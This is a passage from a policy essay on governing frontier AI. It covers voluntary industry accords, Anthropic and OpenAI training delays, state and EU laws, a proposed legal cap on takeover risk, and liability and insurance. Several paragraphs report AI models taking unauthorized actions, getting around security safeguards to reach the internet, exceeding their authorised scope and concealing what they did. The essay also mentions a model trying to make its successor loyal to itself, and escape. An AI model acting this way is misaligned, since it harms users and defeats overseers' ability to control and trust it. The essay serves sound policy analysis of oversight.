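2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

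The first layer covers training as well as release, so it addresses the stage at which the 2026 break-ins began. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the Accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan's model predicts that even a promise to slow down would not hold without enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

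The signatories and officials disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows for later laws but commits no one to them.

### What the companies did

OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some work by early September. Anthropic paused some training after its models' break-ins and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before it could return to its previous work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and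 pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing.

OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. That month it judged that a model called Astra was its first to cross its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model therefore needed stronger safeguards. The company had begun rewriting its policy in August, as Astra approached the threshold. A developer that revises a rule at that point may be making it stricter based on experience or making it easier to meet, which is one reason to have an outside body write the rules.

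At the end of September OpenAI held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards for staying within its authorised scope and telling users clearly what it had done. According to Huxiu's *国庆黄金周AI巨头动态* (2026), a Chinese industry report, OpenAI soon released GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to Astra on core agent tasks at a fifth of the price.

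OpenAI did delay a flagship product, but it also had an ordinary business reason to do so. Business customers do not want an agent that exceeds its permissions and conceals what it did, and Huxiu reports that some bank analysts considered the delay commercially wise. The delay is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model whose danger customers could not see.

Anthropic took its main unilateral step on November 30, when it postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January to improve security and alignment. It said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes voluntary first steps such as this one and proposes a law they would lead towards. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including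 several senior leaders. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants for everyone. The company's own wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter of the one it would accept under a common rule, much as the models of the race would predict.

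The six-week delay is substantial for a company whose lead may be only a few months, but it is small compared with the recent acceleration. If Anthropic now makes progress twice as fast as a year ago, and the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, a year that included the delay would still produce about 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old speed. The delay's real effect is smaller, because the company can continue reinforcement learning and research on its existing models.

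Other companies followed only in part. OpenAI began working with embedded evaluators from four organisations on November 16, two months after Anthropic committed to doing so. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They too argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Neither Lotz nor Nolan mentions another company that adopted Anthropic's waiting period or matched its new delay.

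Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on November 19, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's price is poor evidence that investors regularly reward caution, though companies would have much less reason to race if investors did. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and investors may have been buying for that reason, or because they thought a company able to delay must be comfortably ahead.

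### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company at the frontier adopts a good practice, and market pressure leads its rivals to copy it. Rivals can use the safety methods the company publishes, and they may have to match its conduct to attract the best researchers. The company's published risk analyses also help the public oversee the whole industry.

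Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says that many joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to mention that practice to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

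The mechanism is plausible because AI researchers understand safety better than most customers do, and companies compete hard to hire them. But Amodei gives no figures, names no practice that spread this way, and has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits.

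Twelve companies had published safety policies within about two years of Anthropic's first, which offers some independent support, but hiring is only one possible cause. Governments secured the promises in Seoul, and California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework. OpenAI adopted embedded evaluators within months of Anthropic, but both companies had just had serious incidents, and the Accord had also called for outside evaluators. To separate these causes, researchers would need a comparable group of companies that never faced Anthropic's example, which doesn't exist because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they all watch one another.

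The policies also show that it is easier for a company to publish a policy like another's than to make the same commitments. Four of the twelve had no conditions for halting development, and Anthropic, whose example was supposed to raise the others' standards, has since withdrawn its own promise to pause. Recruits can easily see whether a company has published a policy, but it is harder to see how the company would behave if following the policy meant losing its lead.

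Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic has to race to lead, which makes its rivals race too. Amodei admits that while a leading company has more influence on others, being ahead also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes, and that even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate.

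The disagreement depends on how much Anthropic's example reduced the industry's hazard and how much its presence at the frontier increased it, and nobody has measured either. If the example reduced the hazard by 20 percent and the presence increased it by 25 percent, the two effects would cancel exactly (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Anthropic's sacrifices count in its favour, but they cannot settle the question because they don't show how much Anthropic sped up its rivals.

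An analysis from Fudan University describes Anthropic's safety statements as part of a strategy to strengthen its market position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. The February rewrite fits that prediction, while the November delay is some evidence against it. Outsiders cannot tell from either decision what the company would do if it had much more to lose.

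Karpf's stronger point is that good intentions are not enough. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf notes that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that legal backing to end up serving the companies they are supposed to check.

Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already asked governments to require embedded evaluators, and he has since proposed a law. But a company that helps write the law can still favour rules that suit it. Anthropic writes in its own policy that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant frontier developers and decided which safety arguments were adequate.

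## Regulation: disclosure, audits and the power to stop a model

A law applies to every company in a race at once, and no company can withdraw it when complying becomes hard. But most frontier AI laws passed so far only require developers to disclose what they are doing, and none sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. The table lists the rules roughly from least to most binding.

| Rule | Developers it applies to | When it acts | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
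|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Those that train a model with over 10^26 FLOP; most duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | Before release and during internal use | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | The same, plus a yearly audit | Fines, with a separate limit for repeats | Takes effect on January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
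| EU AI Act | Those with a model above 10^25 FLOP, or one that the EU designates | From training until the model leaves the market | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of advanced models | When a catastrophe is imminent | The government blocks the model | Draft |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier developers | Before training and before internal use | The government blocks risky training | Essay |
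| AI Futures Project's risk cap | Each frontier developer | Continuously | Not specified | Proposal |

### Disclosure and incident reports

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the American think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and codes and finds four duties in all of them. A developer must write a framework for managing severe risks, publish at least a summary of it, assess its models' risks, and take steps to reduce them.

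SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and California's attorney general can fine those that don't. This gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. But each developer decides what to promise, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, when the law was already in force. The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is harder to break than a strict one. Stelling and colleagues note that legislators increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold companies to account, yet none of the 12 frameworks they reviewed set an acceptable probability of harm.

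Developers must also report serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours. Which incidents count matters more than the deadline. California's SB 53 lists four kinds. Three apply only if someone was hurt or a catastrophic risk caused harm. The fourth applies only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so even if the law had covered the model, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it met the fourth definition.

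The threshold of 10^26 FLOP also leaves out many models. In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI's public estimates put only three models above it: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Counting the models above the threshold may be a poor way to count dangerous ones, since Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were below it. Being based in another state is less of a loophole, because the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use.

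*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early but may leave people exposed if they wait. California's SB 53 is mainly meant to produce evidence for later laws, by having companies disclose how they manage risk. The report adds that the state still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Disclosure reduces the probability of catastrophe only if someone acts on what it reveals, and SB 53 does not give the state the power to halt a training run.

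### Yearly audits in Illinois

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers will have to hire an outside auditor every year. Disclosure to the state and whistleblower protections start in 2027, and the duties to keep a framework and have it audited start in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company that grows large enough later will have 90 days to comply with the audit requirement, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

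Illinois also requires faster incident reporting than California. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers must report a critical incident to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours. They must also send the agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally and may never release.

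Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift from trusting developers' own documents to having outsiders verify them. This is an improvement. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons missed many contractors' conversations for 11 months, and an auditor who compared the filters' coverage with the company's promises might have noticed sooner. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks, not whether its models are safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The law bars private lawsuits, so only the attorney general can enforce it.

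Mandatory audits have been hard to get through legislatures. CSIS reports that the first version of New York's act and a July 2025 version of California's required them, and that both states removed the requirement before the bills became law. Davis Wright Tremaine says the three state laws together act as a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. If so, one state's audit requirement could improve oversight nationwide, but the country could lose that benefit if the state dropped the requirement.

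### Europe's duty to reduce risk

The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, which in May 2026 covered about 18 of the models that Epoch AI tracked. The EU's AI Office can also designate a smaller model if it poses a systemic risk, so training efficiently enough to stay below the threshold does not necessarily exempt a developer. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Systemic risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, as well as the catastrophes covered by the American laws.

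A code of practice explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs must define in advance which risks it considers acceptable. It may then continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks meet that standard. This limits risk directly instead of just revealing it, but each company defines "acceptable" for itself and need not express it as a probability. The code also requires outside evaluations, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

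The reporting deadlines depend on the harm. CSIS lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fit this list much more easily than California's. However, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty depends on the definition of a serious incident, whose scope is legally uncertain.

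The Act applies during training, because a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. But its duties mainly cover models that companies put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

The European Commission can order a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The EU therefore already has the legal power to stop a model, at least after release. The Commission could not fine these providers until August 2026, a year after their duties began, so there has been little time to see how strictly it will enforce those duties.

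### A fine against a lead

A fine deters a company only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. The smallest company subject to the main Californian duties has revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for one violation is less than a day of its revenue.

A lead can be worth far more than the fine for breaking a rule. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in the race between American companies. Suppose a developer has annual sales of $20 billion, and obeying a rule would delay its next model by six weeks and cost it 2 percent of those sales, or $400 million. A $1 million fine is a 400th of that, and even a fine of $1 million a day would total only $42 million over the six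 weeks.

The EU's maximum fine for this company would be $600 million, which is enough to deter it if the chance of paying the full amount is above two thirds. If the lead were worth 10 percent of a year's sales, or $2 billion, the fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to pay the maximum.

Companies have other reasons to obey the law. A violation would embarrass them in front of customers and recruits, and could help people who sue them. Publishing a framework or filing a report is also a small burden, so a small fine may be enough to make companies do it. A small fine is unlikely to be enough when a rule would make a company give up its lead. Regulators could then impose much larger fines, or block the model so that the company gains no advantage from breaking the rule.

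### When a weak rule makes things worse

A rule can also do harm if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety. The developer then decides how safe and how capable to make the system, the specialist improves it further, and the two share the revenue. If a weak minimum applies only to the specialist, the final product can be less safe than with no rule.

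Suppose that without a rule the developer does six units of safety work and the specialist adds two, for a total of eight. The developer does this much because the specialist would not make up the difference, and an unsafe product would sell badly. A new law then forbids the specialist from selling any product with fewer than seven units. The developer can now do one unit and leave the other six to the specialist, who must do them to be allowed to sell. The product is a little less attractive, but the developer saves most of what it spent on safety. Total safety falls from eight units to seven because the law let the developer shift work to the specialist.

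A minimum of nine would have raised safety in this example. Laufer and colleagues also find that suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and performance and leave both companies better off, because each can count on the other to meet its standard.

The model gives a reason not to regulate only the uses of AI. The American state laws mostly avoid this problem by placing duties on developers, and a Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposal would go further by regulating large developers as organisations rather than regulating individual models or uses. This approach suits the dangers of a training run particularly well, because there is no specialist to take over the safety work during the run, and a developer's research, security and internal use of models all affect the risk even if no single model crosses a threshold.

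### Federal powers to block a model

The White House came close to requiring powerful new models to pass a government review before release. It considered the requirement after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, but the order it issued in June made the review voluntary. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that the government can get up to 30 days of early access under the order. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

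According to CSIS, the government used export controls on June 12 to block people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The government evidently has some power to restrict a model. A law could specify when and how it may do so, and could cover training as well as access.

Congress has not passed a law to regulate the most advanced AI systems. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they take part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. In June 2026, OpenAI published *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which argues that democratic processes, rather than any one company, should decide the pace of AI. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation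 published a plan in which the government would set binding standards, fine companies that miss them and issue emergency orders that a court would promptly review. The government itself would do most of the checking (ARI, 2026).

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would let the government act against a model only in cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). TechSpot puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Critics objected that the bill would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable.

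Any law of this kind has to define catastrophe, and California's uses similar numbers. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. If a training run had a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction within a year, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, but a court might well find that no catastrophe was imminent. By the time a catastrophe was imminent, the model might already have escaped or helped to build a more dangerous successor.

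The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, released a model bill on December 4 that would shift the burden of proof from the government to developers. Its *AI Threat Prevention Act* would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys a dangerous system, and would ban the most dangerous systems outright. Tests can rarely establish the probability of a very rare disaster, so many models could be allowed if the government had to prove danger but stopped if developers had to prove safety.

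Amodei's November outline is stricter than his company's draft bill. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. A company would have to assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block training that was too risky. These rules would have applied at the stages where the break-ins of 2026 began. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

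In *How to pace the US frontier*, an AI Futures Project proposal, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government could make AI companies slow down today with almost no preparation. For example, it could temporarily require them to spend all their computing on serving customers, leaving none for improving their models. They see this as a stopgap until the government can enforce rules that let training resume.

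### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei's speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would keep each new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports his view that models cannot yet build their successors without human help but could do so in the near future.

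A law that delays internal deployment would have to define when the delay starts and what it forbids. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer file a hash of the model's weights with an auditor to identify the version being delayed. For a set number of days, perhaps 10 at first and later up to 90, the developer could use that version only for safety tests, though it could continue training the same weights. If the rule stopped training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

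The rule would apply to any model family with a version substantially more capable than the last version that completed its waiting period. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model already causing damage.

Such a wait may gain less time than it seems to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied it to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new generation, but it is still short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two.

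Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that rapid self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. Six such waits would total 84 days, and Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half of that.

Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer wait, about nine months, before a developer could use a model for AI research. The public would then often have the model first, which would give society more warning of what AI can do. The rule would have its largest effect if AI began to improve itself quickly and would impose little burden if it did not, so people who doubt that it will have less reason to object. But auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research and whether to exempt safety work.

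A waiting period limits the speed of progress but does not by itself limit the probability of catastrophe. It reduces that probability if the developer uses the wait to find and fix problems, or if safety research advances faster than the models. A developer that spent the 60 days only waiting for permission would reduce the risk very little.

### A legal cap on estimated risk

Lifland and colleagues' ideal rule is a legal cap on risk itself. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them employee-level access to each frontier company. Each assessor would estimate the probability that a company's operations will cause an irreversible AI takeover within a given period. The company's official figure would be a weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights used for every company, and would have to stay below the cap.

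The weight given to each assessor could decide the result. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.3, 0.8 and 2.5 percent, and the cap is 1 percent. With equal weights the average is 1.2 percent, and the company has to slow down or add safeguards. If the third assessor counts for a fifth and the other two for two fifths each, the average is 0.94 percent, and the company may continue.

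The cap of about 1 percent a month comes from a worked example. The assessors expect that at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75 percent chance of takeover. They think regulation could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. A probability of 40 percent corresponds to an accumulated hazard of −ln(0.6), or about 0.51. Three companies at 1 percent each add 0.03 a month, so they would use up this allowance in

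0.51 / 0.03 = 17 months.

The cap therefore meets the target only if the dangerous period lasts about a year and a half. If regulation stretched it to 30 months and the companies stayed at the cap throughout, the accumulated hazard would be 0.9 and the chance of takeover 59 percent. To keep that chance at 40 percent, the average would have to fall to about 0.57 percent per company. A law could instead cap the total for the whole period and divide it among the companies. Lifland and colleagues would allow more risk in some months than others, because the later stages are probably more dangerous.

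This is the only rule in the table that puts a number on the probability of catastrophe, but it limits only the assessors' estimate of that probability. If the true hazard were twice their estimate, companies that kept to the 40 percent allowance would face a 64 percent chance of takeover. Lifland and colleagues admit that the threshold is enormously high by the standards of aviation, and that even meeting it might be extremely difficult.

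The cap would reward companies for anything that makes them safer, including measures that a limit on computing would not reward. A company could lower its score by choosing a less efficient but more transparent design, paying for better monitoring, or authorizing a named person to shut down a misbehaving model. It could move faster when it had a strong argument that this was safe. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the assessors could raise their estimates until the company withdrew the model.

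The same flexibility makes the rule easy to abuse. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could punish a company it disliked by giving more weight to the harshest assessor. Bias in these judgements would be hard to prove, whereas a limit on computing is the same for everyone and leaves records that others can check. Lifland and colleagues also worry that assessors who look only a few months ahead would give companies little reason to invest in long-term safety research.

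Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that AI systems estimate the risk. An outside body or government agency would build several forecasting systems on top of frontier models, with read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. These systems would forecast the chance of specific events, such as a biological disaster, over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, and a high forecast would trigger regulation. They could keep up with rapid research better than human assessors, and asking about specific events makes the forecasts easier to interpret. But forecasters built on frontier models might share the flaws of the models they assess, so several could miss the same danger.

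### Objections to strong rules

Critics warn of regulatory capture, in which incumbents may use regulation to protect themselves. One worry is that the cost of compliance will keep out smaller competitors. The state laws largely avoid this by applying their main duties only to companies with over $500 million in revenue.

The greater worry is that companies could get rules that demand very little. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that copied existing industry practice became law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. None of the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes that requirement.

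Companies could also use a federal law to override stricter state laws (preemption). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, finds that OpenAI's blueprint sets out preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the system would need. Congress could then abolish the audits in Illinois in return for duties that nobody knows how to check. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should instead mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling". The risk of capture is a good reason to keep companies from writing the rules, but it doesn't justify having no rules, because the same companies would then decide everything themselves.

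Governments also lack experts who can judge whether a frontier model is safe, and companies can usually pay them more. The pool is small. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, about a fifth of what one company would lose through a six-week delay in the earlier example. ARI proposes that the government accredit private verifiers and eventually assign one to each type of risk, so that developers could not choose the most lenient.

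Money alone may not make regulation work. In RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, experts assessed 11 kinds of policy and rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions among the least promising. They preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and as the exercise went on they became more sceptical that most of the policies were feasible. Their doubts deserve weight, but companies weakened their voluntary standards when competition increased, so mandatory rules may still be better even if they are harder to carry out.

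Rules with vague triggers invite disputes about whether they apply. ARI would base its threshold on spending and computing, which a company's own engineers and lawyers can check without waiting for an official decision. A company that passed the threshold would have 60 days to file a framework covering five areas, from weapons to automated AI research. However, an efficient developer can build a dangerous model while staying below the threshold. Europe's combination of a fixed threshold and a power to designate other models is better, though it gives officials more discretion. A rule that blocks a model will always require some judgement, and a quick appeal to a court can limit the misuse of that judgement.

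Finally, strict rules may help foreign rivals. *Radical Optionality* warns that such rules could drive development to countries with less oversight. The state laws reduce the incentive to move, because they apply where a model is used, even if it was developed elsewhere. But they don't bind a Chinese company with no American customers, or a government that develops AI for its own use.

Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and algorithms. They put the American lead at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The United States could also use the time to protect its models from theft, since a faster race does little for its lead if China can steal the results. If China were about to overtake it, the United States could speed up again.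 By this estimate, American regulation alone can gain about a year, whereas an agreement that included China could gain several years or even decades.

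## Liability and insurance

Liability law makes a company pay for the harm it causes and lets the company work out how to prevent it, so regulators don't have to specify every precaution in advance. If a precaution costs $1 million and prevents an expected $5 million of harm, a company liable for the harm saves money by taking the precaution, even if regulators don't know about it. Insurance can spread the payment over many years and give the insurer a financial reason to monitor the company. Liability and insurance work well for car accidents, but an AI catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer owns.

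### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a shortcut in safety work would earn a company $10 billion but add a 0.1 percent chance of $100 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss is $100 billion, ten times the company's gain. But the company can lose no more than it is worth. If it is worth $1 trillion, its expected loss is 0.1 percent of that, or $1 billion, so on average it gains $9 billion by taking the shortcut.

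Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay for the harm it might cause. The threat of a lawsuit therefore deters it too little. It would take the shortcut at any added risk below 1 percent, although society is worse off if it does so at any added risk above 0.01 percent.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence of this effect among polluters, and evidence that requiring them to carry insurance can help. But Trout concludes that the effect is not the main problem insurance could solve at the largest AI companies. Trout considered whether a company could survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one customer. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay that much, though in 2025 several AI startups probably could not. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much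 differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, and gives more importance to competition for customers, overconfident founders, and the fact that safety research benefits rivals who did not pay for it.

That conclusion holds only for harms that insurance could cover. No company could meet the $100 trillion liability in the example, and $20 billion would pay for only 0.02% of it.

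Even a company that can afford to pay damages may never have to. Trout expects courts to struggle to hold any developer responsible for harm that arises from many AI agents interacting. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026), which Trout co-wrote, adds that courts are slow and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in expert investigations of what went wrong. Liability also can't be enforced after human extinction, because no one would be left to sue.

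### Negligence and strict liability

A company pays for harm it causes under a negligence rule only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

Suppose an extra month of testing would cost $50 million and lower the chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. The testing would prevent $100 million of expected harm, so in theory a company that skips it is negligent. Trout notes that in practice courts mostly compare a company's behaviour with industry norms, so if no developer does the extra testing, a victim may lose the case. Under strict liability, the company is liable even if it followed those norms, so the testing is worth paying for as long as the company could pay $100 billion in damages.

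The rules also differ in what a careful company has to pay. If a 0.1 percent chance of the accident remains after all reasonable precautions, the public bears the resulting $100 million of expected harm under a negligence rule. Under strict liability the developer bears it, and might then decide that the training run is not worth doing.

Strict liability also makes it harder for a company to save money by hiring lawyers instead of safety engineers. A company accused of negligence gains by hiding evidence that it was careless, and its insurer may help hide it. Under strict liability, the main question is whether the company's model caused the harm. Trout favours strict liability for a narrow class of catastrophes, with a cap on liability and a rule that victims can sue only the developer.

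Legislators have mostly not followed this advice. The European Union withdrew its planned AI Liability Directive in 2025. A bill in Ohio would have the state license private verifiers, and courts would presume a company not liable for harms in any category a verifier had approved. A victim could overturn that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of deliberate misconduct or concealment.

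CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September 2026, recommends licensing such verifiers because they would let insurers see how companies use AI. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, sponsored the research. Verification could help insurers even if verified companies got no protection from lawsuits. That protection would weaken companies' incentive to prevent dangers the verifier missed.

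### Damages for near misses

A court cannot collect $100 trillion after a catastrophe, but it may be able to collect a smaller sum after an accident that could have become one. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to award punitive damages in such cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which Weil co-wrote, describes the aim as making the company pay for the loss one could have expected beforehand.

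The size of the award follows from the part of the harm that a court could never collect. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe that does harm H, let W be the company's worth, and let q be the chance of a near miss that leaves the company solvent. The damages D for each near miss should satisfy

qD = p(H − W), so D = p(H − W)/q.

In the shortcut example, p(H − W) is 0.1 percent of $99 trillion, or $99 billion. If the shortcut also has a 20 percent chance of causing a near miss, the award should be $495 billion. The company could just about pay that, and the shortcut would no longer be profitable. If the chance of a near miss is only 5 percent, the award should be nearly $2 trillion, which is more than the company is worth. The method therefore works only if near misses are at least about 100 times as likely as the catastrophe, and it does not cover a disaster that comes without warning.

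Courts would also have to estimate p. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did minimal economic damage, so ordinary compensation would be small. Punitive damages would depend on the chance that the same carelessness would have caused a catastrophe, and no expert could give a jury a reliable figure. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court has said they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. An award of $495 billion for an accident that cost $100 million would be 4,950 times the compensation, so Weil's proposal would probably need a new law.

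A company that could owe hundreds of billions of dollars for a near miss also has a strong incentive to conceal it. CSIS recommends nearly the opposite approach, a confidential database of AI incidents modelled on one for American aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of reports a year to the aviation database, partly because reporting gives them some protection from punishment. Courts could reduce damages for companies that report promptly, but the reduction would have to be very large to outweigh the incentive to conceal.

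### When insurers make companies safer

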